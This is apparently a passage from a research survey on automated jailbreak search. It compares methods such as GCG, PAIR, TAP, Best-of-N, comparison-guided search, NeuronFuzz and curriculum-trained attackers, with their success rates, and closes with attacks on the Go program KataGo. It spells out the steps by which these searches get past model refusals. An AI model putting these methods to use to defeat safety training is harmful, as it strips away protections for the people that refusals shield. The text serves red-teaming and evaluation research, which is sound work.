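Most programs that search for jailbreaks aim directly at a harmful answer and don't measure inconsistency. A judge's yes-or-no verdict on each reply can't guide such a search before the first success, because every verdict until then is "no". If one rewording in 1,000 gets past a model's refusals, a search that tries rewordings at random needs 1,000 attempts on average to find one.

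Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuronFuzz* that two failed prompts can both end in a refusal even though one left the model's safety mechanism untouched and the other almost defeated it. More queries mostly produce more identical verdicts, so designers of automated attacks have looked for graded signals to use instead.

### How likely the model is to start agreeing

A common substitute is the proxy goal mentioned earlier, the probability that the reply opens with chosen words of agreement. If x is the prompt and y₁, …, yₙ are the tokens of that opening, the search tries to lower

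loss(x) = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

A prompt that gives the opening a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8, and a prompt that gives it one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9. The model will almost certainly refuse both, but the loss shows that the second is closer to success.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used this loss in Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack that Wang and colleagues later compared with PrecisionDiff. GCG adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request and changes only the suffix. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) describes one step of the search:

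1. Use gradients to shortlist, for each position in the suffix, the replacement tokens that look most likely to lower the loss.
2. Build a batch of new suffixes, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the shortlist.
3. Compute the loss for every suffix in the batch and keep the one with the lowest.

Adding up the losses for several requests lets the search look for one suffix that works on all of them. The search requires white-box access, but Zou and colleagues found that some of the resulting attacks also worked on models they had only black-box access to.

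The random search in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025; first published in 2024) needs only the log-probabilities of output tokens, not gradients. Some commercial interfaces supply these log-probabilities. The search starts with a 25-token suffix, changes a few neighbouring tokens at random, and keeps the change if the first word of agreement becomes more likely. It runs for up to 10,000 steps and can restart up to ten times. With GPT-4 as the judge, it succeeded on all 50 test requests for each of a dozen models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B.

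The log-probability signal accounts for only part of the attack's success, because the search starts from a handwritten prompt that Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted to some of the models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, that prompt succeeded every time without any search. On Llama-2-7B, the prompt alone never succeeded, and adding random search raised the success rate to about 50%. The rate reached 100% only when the search on a hard request started from a suffix found for an easier one. The log-probabilities also helped identify the easier requests.

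Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. Their suffixes usually read as gibberish, which a filter can detect. Some developers also withhold log-probabilities, as Anthropic does for its Claude models, so later attacks on those models needed another signal.

### One model writing attacks on another

In 2023, Chao and colleagues introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in which one language model attacks another. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. The attacker then uses the prompt, reply and score to write a better prompt. The same year, Mehrotra and colleagues introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which explores several rewrites at once and discards those that have drifted from the original request. Both methods need only black-box access to the target and produce prompts in ordinary language.

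An attacker that can read a refusal has more information than one that sees only a verdict, but this may not be enough to direct the search. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR on Llama-2-7B for 15 rounds instead of the usual three. The extra rounds produced only two more successes, or 11% of the total. After a few refusals, the attacker tended to drift away from the original request.

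Sabbaghi and colleagues extended this approach by giving the attacker a graded signal. Their search works as follows:

1. The attacker writes 16 prompts from a set of working instructions.
2. The program ranks the prompts by the target's loss, the same quantity that GCG lowers.
3. A feedback model explains what the better prompts have in common, and a refining model revises the instructions accordingly. They do this eight times, which gives eight new sets of instructions.
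4. The program scores each set by the lowest loss among the prompts it produces, keeps up to 32 sets, and continues from the best.

Fifteen rounds take 240 queries to the target and about 1,900 further loss calculations. The table shows success rates on 50 tasks from HarmBench, a standard test set. TAP-T is a version of TAP. Developers had trained the last three models to resist attacks.

| Target | Loss-guided | TAP-T | PAIR | Random search | GCG |
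|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 48% | 34% | 48% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 76% | 66% | 100% | 44% |
| Llama-3-8B-RR | 44% | 32% | 22% | 0% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B-v2-RR | 70% | 40% | 32% | 0% | 6% |
| R2D2 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 12% | 0% |

The random search in this comparison couldn't start from suffixes found for easier requests, which may explain why it reached only 48% on Llama-2-7B. GCG's figure for that model is also lower than the 54% Andriushchenko and colleagues cite from an earlier study, perhaps because the requests and judges differed.

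Two results suggest that the ranking itself helps. When Sabbaghi and colleagues reversed the order of the prompts given to the feedback model, the success rate fell. A weaker attacker model lowered success on Llama-3-8B from 66% to 20% for PAIR and from 76% to 18% for TAP-T, but only from 88% to 64% for the loss-guided search. The loss is still a proxy. Successful attacks on Llama-3-8B-RR didn't produce the chosen opening, and sometimes the model refused at first and then complied.

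For closed models, Sabbaghi and colleagues had to use the losses of other models. They averaged the losses of three open models and tried every prompt the search produced on the closed model. At least one prompt worked for 56% of tasks on OpenAI's o1-preview, compared with 20% for TAP-T. On GPT-4o, the two methods performed about equally, with 86% for theirs and 88% for TAP-T. When they sent o1-preview only the prompt ranked best by a single open model's loss, it worked for 10% to 14% of tasks. The other models' losses thus helped to generate candidates but were poor predictors of which one would succeed.

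### Looking for many kinds of failure

A search that always builds on its best prompt may keep finding the same weakness. Rainbow Teaming (2024) fills a grid in which each cell combines a type of risk with a style of attack, and keeps the best prompt found for each cell. A mediocre prompt stays in its cell until the search finds a better one, so the search continues in areas that it would otherwise abandon.

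*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) searches for varied attacks in a much larger space. It combines 50,500 harmful requests with 13,311 tactics collected from the internet. Each attack uses one request and two tactics, which gives more than eight trillion combinations. An earlier method, WildTeaming, picked combinations at random.

Their program draws 500 random combinations for each trial. A small neural network predicts how well each will do and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then draws a random score from each predicted range and picks the combination with the highest score. It therefore favours combinations that resemble past successes, but sometimes tries unfamiliar ones. An attacker model turns the chosen combination into a prompt, and the program updates the network with the judge's verdict on the reply.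 The program never reuses a combination that has succeeded.

| Target | Random combinations | Network, more exploration | Network, less exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Each figure is the share of 10,000 trials that succeeded. The network can learn from verdicts alone because even random combinations succeeded hundreds of times, and because it applies what it learns from one combination to similar ones. It would have almost nothing to learn from if a model refused all but one of 10,000 random attempts. The same judge supplied the training verdicts and measured the network's success, so part of the gain may come from replies that the judge wrongly counts as harmful.

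### Trying again without feedback

Best-of-N, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses no feedback to choose its next attempt. It makes random changes to a refused prompt, samples a reply, and repeats this up to N times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For p = 2%, the chance of at least one success is 87% after 100 attempts. For p = 0.01%, it is only 1% after 100 attempts but 63% after 10,000. Requests in a test set have different values of p. Attacks tend to succeed early on requests with high p, leaving those with low p, so the overall success rate rises more and more slowly.

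Hughes and colleagues reported that success follows a power law in N, the number of variations tried per request, which would let developers predict from a small test how well a model withstands a long attack. Biroli (2026) disputes this in *Escaping Alignment*. In his model, the exponent rises slowly with N, so a power law fitted to a short test can underestimate success in a long one. His model, fitted to at most 100 variations per request, predicted success for up to 10,000. He tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion weights. In most tests, he added noise to the prompt's internal representation, which requires white-box access, instead of changing its characters.

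### Asking the target to compare two prompts

When an interface returns only text, an attacker can ask the target model for a signal. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, first tried asking models for a confidence score. In a test with images, the scores were nearly always 0, 5 or 95, which was too coarse to show small improvements. Models also often refused to rate jailbreak prompts.

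Asking a model which of two candidates was closer to the attacker's goal worked better. The search makes a random change to a suffix, asks the target to compare the old version with the new one, and keeps whichever the target picks. Zhang and colleagues checked the method on an open image model whose internal scores they could read. The model sometimes picked a worse candidate, but only when the two were nearly equal. More often it rejected a better one, which slows the search but doesn't move it away from the goal.

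The jailbreak search covered 50 harmful requests, with a limit of 200 queries each. It started from the prompts and suffixes that Andriushchenko and colleagues had designed for each model.

| Target | Before the search | Guided by log-probabilities | Guided by comparisons | Mean queries with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
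| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | unavailable | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | unavailable | 40% | 79.3 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the method reached at least 98% success on all six models, but they report 40% for Claude Sonnet 4, the newest. They also don't report how often random changes would have succeeded without comparisons. On GPT-4.1 mini, the starting prompt already worked for 28% of requests and the search needed about five queries on average, so some of the improvement may come from repeated attempts.

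They argue that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they are better at making comparisons. In the image tests, the attack's success rate rose from 5% on the smallest Qwen model to 47% on the largest. The Claude results show the opposite trend, and GPT-4o mini refused to make the comparisons at all, so training can remove the signal that directs the search.

### Reading the model's internal alarm

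Xu and colleagues guide the search with neuron activity inside the target model. They give the model harmful and harmless requests, in some cases wrapped in the same jailbreak templates, and find the neurons whose activity consistently distinguishes the harmful ones. A simple classifier then turns their activity into an alarm score between 0 and 1. The model computes this activity while reading a prompt, so the search can score the prompt without waiting for a reply.

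NeuronFuzz starts from 64 existing templates and tries to lower the score, leaving the harmful request itself unchanged. In each iteration it does the following:

1. Choose a template, favouring those with low scores but sometimes trying others.
2. Use gradients to find the three words or word parts that most affect the score.
3. Have a small language model suggest replacements that fit the context.
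4. Score up to eight of the resulting templates and add them to the pool.

To test whether the score predicts success, Xu and colleagues put 4,000 harmful requests into templates, sorted them by score into ten groups, and measured the success rate in each group. On the three models with enough successes for this test, groups with lower scores almost always had higher success rates (rank correlations between −0.93 and −0.98). Only 1.2% and 0.35% of the prompts succeeded on the other two models, so the evidence for the score is weakest on the kind of model where a graded signal matters most.

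The search itself did well on those two models, the last two in the table. It had 20 iterations for each of 100 harmful questions, and the table shows the share of questions for which each method found a jailbreak. LLM-Fuzzer also mutates templates, but evaluates them by the target's replies.

| Target | Original templates | GCG | PAIR | LLM-Fuzzer | NeuronFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 18% | 19% | 94% | 93% | 100% |
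| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 91% | 81% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4% | 28% | 37% | 49% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 0% | 43% | 48% | 96% |

NeuronFuzz has the largest lead on the two models where the original templates almost never worked. One would expect this if its advantage comes from distinguishing between failed prompts. Templates it optimised on open models also worked on six proprietary models, with an average success rate of 44%.

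### Training an attacker on weakened targets

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, can produce an attacker that writes jailbreaks, but it faces the same shortage of feedback. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) uses a training method that compares the rewards of prompts within a group. If all 64 prompts in a group earn zero, the attacker learns nothing from them. When one prompt in 10,000 succeeds, this happens in more than 99% of groups.

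Their solution is to make the target easier at first. They train a change to the target's weights, ΔW, that suppresses its refusals, and then apply it at an adjustable strength α:

W(α) = W₀ + α · ΔW

Here W₀ stands for the original weights. Training starts at α = 1, where the target rarely refuses. Whenever the attacker's average reward reaches a set threshold, α falls by one step, until the attacker trains against the original target at α = 0. The reward is always an ordinary judge's score, but at each stage some prompts score higher than others.

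Burzyński and colleagues compare this curriculum with two alternatives, training on the original target alone and the propensity bound, which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2025. The propensity bound samples harmful replies from a weakened target, then rewards a prompt according to how likely the original target is to give the same replies.

| Test and target | Original target only | Propensity bound | Curriculum |
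|---|---|---|---|
| One behaviour, Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0–10% | under 1% to 50% |
| One behaviour, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 0% | 0% | under 1% to 34% |
| One behaviour, gpt-oss-120b | 0–16% | about 0% | 26–61% |
| 39 unseen behaviours, Gemma 4 31B | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| 39 unseen behaviours, gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

These are success rates for a single prompt and reply, averaged over three training runs. A reply counted as a success only if it met every criterion of a strict judge. In the first three rows, each attacker trained on one prohibited behaviour, which Burzyński and colleagues picked because an untrained attacker had failed to elicit it in thousands of attempts. In the last two rows, each attacker trained on eight behaviours and was then tested on 39 others.

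The curriculum clearly works better on single, difficult behaviours, although some runs on Gemma 4 never succeeded. With several behaviours, the propensity bound does better on both targets, and on gpt-oss-120b even unaided training slightly outperforms the curriculum. This is probably because a mixed set contains some easy behaviours. The attacker earns its first rewards on those, and what it learns may help with the harder ones.

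### Do any of these signals measure inconsistency?

The loss and the alarm score each rate a single prompt without comparing outputs, so they are not inconsistency signals. A search that lowers the loss may cross the refusal boundary, but it won't necessarily stop there, because the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more likely to agree. The judge in PAIR, TAP and the curriculum also rates one reply at a time.

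Best-of-N relies on the model refusing some versions of a request and answering another, but it doesn't measure this inconsistency or use it to choose what to try next.

The comparison method uses the target's answer to determine which of two prompts is better for the attacker, not to find a conflict between two outputs. The comparison itself can be checked for consistency, since the target should pick the same prompt when their order is swapped. The smallest Qwen model in the image tests failed this check by always picking the first option. When Zhang and colleagues started the search from images that had fooled other models, the comparisons did not improve the attack's 67% success rate against it. In this case inconsistency protected the model, because consistent answers would have been more useful to the attacker.

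The propensity bound comes closest to using inconsistency to direct the search, because it compares how likely two versions of a model are to give a particular reply. But it rewards agreement, so a prompt scores well if the original target is about as likely as the weakened one to give the harmful reply. PrecisionDiff instead looks for prompts on which two versions disagree.

### How current models stand with and without attack

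*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was largest for requests about violent crime, from 1.56% to 16.67%.

The averages combine very different results across models. Unsafe replies rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, but by only 3.3 points for GPT-OSS 120B. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't tell whether these three models recognised the attacks or failed to understand the altered requests.

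Their judges were also unreliable. In a human-labelled sample, the judges passed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second rate can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judges would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all replies, about twice the share they flagged under attack. The sample was probably harder to judge than most replies, but the true rates remain uncertain.

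Disagreement between models did help to choose the requests. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two. For each type of hazard, they shortlisted the 75 remaining prompts that the most models had answered safely, and two people picked 24 of them. This selection favours requests that only a few models answer unsafely, so the 11.08% isn't the rate for harmful requests in general.

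The benchmark uses fixed single-message attacks and doesn't adapt them to the model's replies. This probably makes some models look safer than they are. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B were among the least affected models. But Burzyński and colleagues trained attackers that succeeded with 44% to 63% of single prompts on the same two models, for behaviours outside the attackers' training set. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

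## When is an inconsistency signal worth its queries?

Searches for contradictions and for jailbreaks usually look for different failures, so a tester has to decide which failure she wants to find before comparing how many queries each search needs.

| | Search guided by inconsistency | Search guided by attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Access | usually outputs only; token-level entropy and PrecisionDiff need more | outputs only for PAIR and TAP; gradients or activations for GCG and NeuronFuzz |
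| Judge | unnecessary if the contradiction is itself the failure; otherwise needed to confirm harm | always needed to confirm harm |
| Calls for one score | two or more, except for token-level entropy | often one |
| What a find proves | at least one output is wrong, if the check is sound | the model gave the kind of answer the judge looks for |
| Limit on variety | the rules that people thought of | the failures that the judge recognises |

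The number of queries per failure varies widely. The genetic search that Fluri and colleagues ran on a chess program used between 1,000 and 2,500 ratings for each board with a gap above 0.75. The jailbreak search that asks the target to compare two prompts needed between 5 and 79 queries per request on average. These figures don't show which approach is more efficient, because the programs and the failures differed too much.

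A direct comparison on language models would run both kinds of search on the same model with the same budget, then count the harmful answers each finds. None of the language-model studies above does this. PrecisionDiff's comparison with GCG comes closest, but it did not count jailbreaks that worked on both versions of the model.

### Sampling one prompt repeatedly

Part of the answer follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model complies with a prompt with probability p, and a tester samples k independent replies. The chance that the replies include both a refusal and a compliant answer is

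1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the chance that at least one reply complies is, as for Best-of-N,

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each of k replies complies independently with probability p, the chance that the replies disagree is lower than the chance that at least one complies by pᵏ, the probability that they all comply. With eight replies and p = 0.02, both chances are 14.9%. At p = 0.9, the chance of a disagreement is 57%, while the chance of at least one compliant reply is over 99.9%.

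The same holds in every run, not just on average. Replies to a prompt can disagree only if at least one of them complies, and a reliable judge would already have counted that reply as a jailbreak. So disagreement never reveals a failure before the judge does.

Disagreement can still help when no reliable judge exists, for instance because only a person could tell whether a reply is harmful. The tester could read the replies to the prompts whose replies vary most. She needs to measure variation in meaning, because wording varies even on harmless prompts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each, at temperature 0. The replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

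A graded signal such as token-level entropy could also help when every reply is a refusal, but it would have to be at least as useful as the alternatives, the loss and NeuronFuzz's alarm score.

The remaining possibility is that a model's behaviour on one prompt predicts which other prompts will break it.

### Different wordings instead of repeated attempts

A tester can benefit from inconsistency between wordings without measuring it. Suppose half the wordings of a task never succeed and the other half succeed 10% of the time. If she picks one wording at random and tries it ten times, her chance of at least one success is 33%. If she tries ten different wordings once each, her chance is 40%, because she doesn't risk spending every attempt on a single wording that never works.

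Dalal, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance*, tested this on 60 competition-level programming problems. In their method, a model rewrites the problem k times, changing the background story and the notation, and writes one solution to each version. In the baseline, the model writes k solutions to the original problem. Either method succeeds if at least one solution passes the problem's tests.

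Models may have seen public problems in training, which would favour the original wording. Dalal and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, replacing each original with one of its rewritten versions. The table shows success rates for different values of k.

| Model and problems | Method | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, public | repeat | 29.8% | 40.4% | 44.1% | 47.5% |
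| | reword | 26.5% | 40.3% | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| o3-mini, public | repeat | 57.1% | 70.4% | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| | reword | 55.3% | 70.9% | 74.5% | 76.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewritten | repeat | 26.2% | 37.2% | 40.8% | 42.7% |
| | reword | 26.5% | 40.3% | 44.7% | 48.2% |
| o3-mini, rewritten | repeat | 56.4% | 69.6% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| | reword | 55.3% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 76.6% |

With one attempt, rewording usually does slightly worse. It overtakes repetition as k grows because it helps most on hard problems. Dalal and colleagues explain this with a simple model, in which rewording shifts a problem's success probability up or down by a random amount of at most w, but never below 0 or above 1. If the original wording never succeeds, half of the rewordings also fail every time, and the other half succeed with an average probability of w/2. The overall average is w/4, so k rewordings succeed with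 probability

1 − (1 − w/4)ᵏ

For w = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 40%, while repeating the original never succeeds. The result depends on the assumption that half of all rewordings make an unsolvable problem solvable, which seems generous, especially for a request that a model has learned to refuse.

The gains on the rewritten problems may also be overstated. Dalal and colleagues calculated the table's figures from estimated success probabilities. For those problems, they estimated the success probability of repetition from 20 solutions and that of rewording from 480. If repetition's true success probability on a problem is 2%, there is a 67% chance that all 20 solutions fail, and the calculation then gives repetition a 0% chance of success at every k. For such a problem, the calculated chance of success in 20 attempts would average 23%, when the true chance is 33%.

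The table also doesn't count the calls used to write the new versions. If writing each version takes one call, ten rewordings use about as many calls as 20 repetitions. In that comparison, repetition does better on the public problems, with 47.5% against 44.6% for Claude and 75.7% against 74.5% for o3-mini. On the rewritten problems, rewording does better for Claude and ties for o3-mini. However, a cheaper model could do the rewriting, and a tester limited mainly by queries to the target wouldn't count those calls.

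Programming problems also come with tests, which guard against rewordings that change the problem. Experts judged that 6% of the reworded problems were no longer equivalent to the original, but a solution to the wrong problem fails the original's tests. Jailbreaks lack this safeguard. If rewording removes a request's harmful meaning, the model answers it, and a careless judge may count the answer as a successful jailbreak.

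### Choosing which prompts to search

Most seed prompts may never lead to a jailbreak, so a signal that takes few queries to compute could save queries overall by identifying the promising ones. In an invented example, a tester has 1,000 seed prompts, and a search that always uses 200 queries per prompt would find jailbreaks from 50 of them. Searching all 1,000 takes 200,000 queries, or 4,000 per successful prompt.

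Now suppose she first measures a signal that takes 8 queries per prompt and flags 60% of the breakable prompts and 20% of the others. Measuring it takes 8,000 queries, and it flags 30 breakable prompts and 190 others. Searching those 220 takes another 44,000 queries. She uses 52,000 queries in all to find 30 breakable prompts, or 1,733 per prompt found, and misses the other 20.

Let c be the cost of the signal per prompt, S the cost of a full search, and b the share of prompts that are breakable. Let h be the share of breakable prompts that the signal flags, and f the share of the others that it flags. The signal lowers the cost per find if

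c/S < (1 − b)(h − f)

In the example, 0.04 is well below 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. The table shows what happens when one number changes.

| Change | Queries per find with the signal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,733 | 4,000 |
| It flags 40% of the unbreakable prompts | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| It flags 56% of the unbreakable prompts | 4,013 | 4,000 |
| It flags only 24% of the breakable prompts | 4,033 | 4,000 |
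| It costs 80 queries per prompt | 4,133 | 4,000 |
| A full search costs only 20 queries | 413 | 400 |

Even a weak inconsistency signal can save more queries than it uses when the search would otherwise take many, but a good signal may not if the search is already short. Some of the jailbreak searches that asked the target to compare prompts needed only 5 to 15 queries on average, so a signal could save few of them.

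Nobody seems to have measured h and f for jailbreaks. The language-task experiments by Cho and colleagues give rough estimates for wrong answers. A consistency check failed on about 27% of the questions the model had answered wrongly and 17% of those it had answered correctly. At those rates, the tester in the example would use about 3,200 queries for each breakable prompt found, and would find only about 14 of the 50.

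Such a signal helps a tester who wants every failure only by letting her find some of them sooner. In the original example, searching the 780 unflagged prompts would take 7,800 queries for each of the remaining 20 failures, and the total would be 208,000 queries, compared with 200,000 without the signal.

The signal also has to work on prompts that the model refuses every time, because if the model sometimes answers a prompt, that answer is already a jailbreak. Counting refusals could not have done this in the system-prompt experiments by Park and colleagues. The plain harmful requests all had the same refusal count, so h would have equalled f.

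Log-probabilities, which Andriushchenko and colleagues used in this way, are an alternative that takes fewer queries where they are available. If a one-query signal flagged prompts as accurately as the eight-query one, the number of queries per find would fall to 1,500. An inconsistency signal would have to flag prompts more accurately than log-probabilities do to justify its extra queries.

### Two searches for weaknesses in a Go program

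The closest thing to a real comparison comes from the board game Go, where two groups attacked KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. One group looked for positions that KataGo evaluated inconsistently, and the other trained an opponent to beat it.

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from recorded games and added one or two "meaningless" stones, usually inside territory that one player already controlled. Such stones shouldn't change who is winning or which moves are good. A search succeeded if KataGo handled the original position correctly but misjudged the altered one or chose a losing move in it.

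To check whether the added stones were meaningless, Lan and colleagues used a stronger "examiner", a version of KataGo that looks ahead through 800 simulations. The stones counted as meaningless only if the examiner's estimates of the winning probability before and after the change differed by at most 0.1. Running the examiner on every altered position would have been very slow, since each game had about 600,000 of them.

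They avoided most of this work with an inequality. KataGo's estimate counted as a failure only if it differed from the examiner's estimate of the altered position by at least 0.5. The examiner's estimates of the original and altered positions differ by at most 0.1, so KataGo's estimate had to be at least 0.4 away from the examiner's estimate of the original position. The program could check this without consulting the examiner again, and the check ruled out more than 99% of altered positions.

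This is a real example of a disagreement signal that saves work. It resembles the triage calculation with h equal to 100%, because the inequality ensures that the filter never discards a true failure. The signal also takes little compute, since one estimate from KataGo's network requires about 1/800 of the examiner's work. On KataGo, the search was 80 to 232 times faster than trying everything. Unlike the chess search, however, the program doesn't improve its candidates step by step.

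In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker program by having it play against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as the attacker improved. The attacker learned only from its own moves, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies.

| | Lan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
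|---|---|---|
| Goal | equivalent positions that KataGo judges differently | winning games |
| Judge | a stronger version of KataGo | the rules of the game |
| Result without look-ahead | a losing move in 92% of games | 100% of games won |
| Result with look-ahead | a losing move in 68% of games (50 simulations) | 97% of games won (4,096 simulations) |
| Cost | about 128,000 target calls and 666 examiner calls per game, without look-ahead | 2,223 GPU-days of training, about 14% of KataGo's own |
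| Product | individual positions | a strategy that works from the start of a game |

The 68% figure is imprecise because it comes from 13 of only 19 games. But the trained attacker clearly exposed the more serious weakness. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which takes more than an hour on good home hardware. Lan and colleagues reported that the failures they searched for became harder to find with more simulations, and they acknowledge that they had no way to steer KataGo into the positions they found.

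The position search also has to be repeated for every game, whereas training the attacker takes a lot of computation, but only once, and each win after that takes little. People can learn the attacker's strategy too. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

The winning strategy is to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The estimate then collapses even though the position was already losing, so the weakness does produce an inconsistency. A check that compares estimates on successive moves might flag such a game afterwards. But the search with meaningless stones would probably never have reached one, because it starts from ordinary games and adds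 at most two stones.

Each group criticised the other's definition of a failure. Wang and colleagues call the altered positions unrealistic, because the move history implies that KataGo itself chose to play a pointless stone. An attacker who could force KataGo's moves could simply make it resign. Lan and colleagues object that the attacker's wins depend on a scoring rule for computer Go that counts stones most players would regard as dead. This objection applies to an early attacker that tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon, but not to the strategy in the table, which actually captures the ring.

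The consistency search also relies on human judges, who had more trouble confirming a stronger program's mistakes. Three amateur players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the sampled examples, and agreed on the rest after more thought. They recognised all the bad moves that KataGo made without look-ahead, but only 70% of those it made with look-ahead.

### How many different weaknesses did the attackers find?

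Later work on defences shows how varied the trained attackers' findings were. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, and new attackers beat all of them.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | KataGo-style program's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
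| A different network design, the vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

Each defence worked against the attacks it had seen. After nine rounds, for example, the defended program could beat every earlier attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained the last attacker with only 26% of the computing power used for the defended program.

Almost all the successful attacks used some kind of ring. The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but they were enough to defeat the defences. An attacker trained to win can therefore produce many failures that a person would count as one.

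The main exception was an attacker that tricked KataGo into giving away two stones when the rules would stop it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 simulations but did worse at higher simulation counts. Its training started from an early version of the original attacker, chosen to encourage exploration. A second attacker started from the same version but trained against a different defended program, and it rediscovered the ring. Changing the starting point can therefore add variety, but not reliably.

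The position search examines each game separately, so it doesn't tend to repeat one winning strategy. But the failures it found may also share causes. Lan and colleagues noticed that KataGo's choice often depended too heavily on the most recent move. When they averaged its preferences over two orderings of the latest moves, the success rate with one added stone fell from 84% to 58%. With two stones it fell only from 100% to 89%, so this dependence was not the sole cause.

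The two methods could work together. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so Tseng and colleagues call for ways to generate varied attacks with less computation. Lan and colleagues suggest training an opponent that exploits the blind spots their search finds. Neither group tested the combination.

### How noise can decide the comparison

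In Go the rules determine who won. Jailbreak judges are much less reliable, and their errors can change which search appears better.

Monteuuis and colleagues studied the effect of randomness on four attacks: Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, which spreads a request over several turns of conversation. The targets were five open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They counted a prompt as successful only if all k verdicts from the judge were "harmful". If rⱼ is 1 for a harmful verdict and 0 otherwise, the score is

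r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, with PAIR falling from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when the judge ran at temperature 0, so it came entirely from the judge's randomness. Under the ten-verdict rule, Crescendo's success rate was 32% at temperature 1 and 86% at temperature 0. The order of the attacks stayed the same, so this randomness is less of a concern for anyone who only wants to rank them.

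It is unclear how precise these figures are, because the main text mentions a set of ten prompts but the error margins in the appendix are for 1,000 prompts. With only ten prompts, a single changed verdict moves the result by ten percentage points.

Requiring repeated success could matter even more if the tester applied the rule to fresh replies from the target. A prompt with a compliance probability of 0.5 has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding all ten times. A search that maximises disagreement settles on such prompts, so nearly all of its finds would count as successes if one success in ten were enough, and almost none would if all ten tries had to succeed.

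Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, describe another bias that favours searches that submit many replies for judgment. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, a search that never succeeds has a 39% chance of being credited with a success after 50 replies, and an 87% chance after 200. An inconsistency-guided search may use some of its queries to measure the signal and submit fewer replies, so it would get fewer false successes and seem worse than it is.

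They also compared two common judges on more than five million replies and found that the measured success rates of some attacks differed by up to 25 percentage points between the judges. GCG's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 71% to 85% with slightly different prompt formats, token filters and numerical precision, and fell to 47% without the system prompt.

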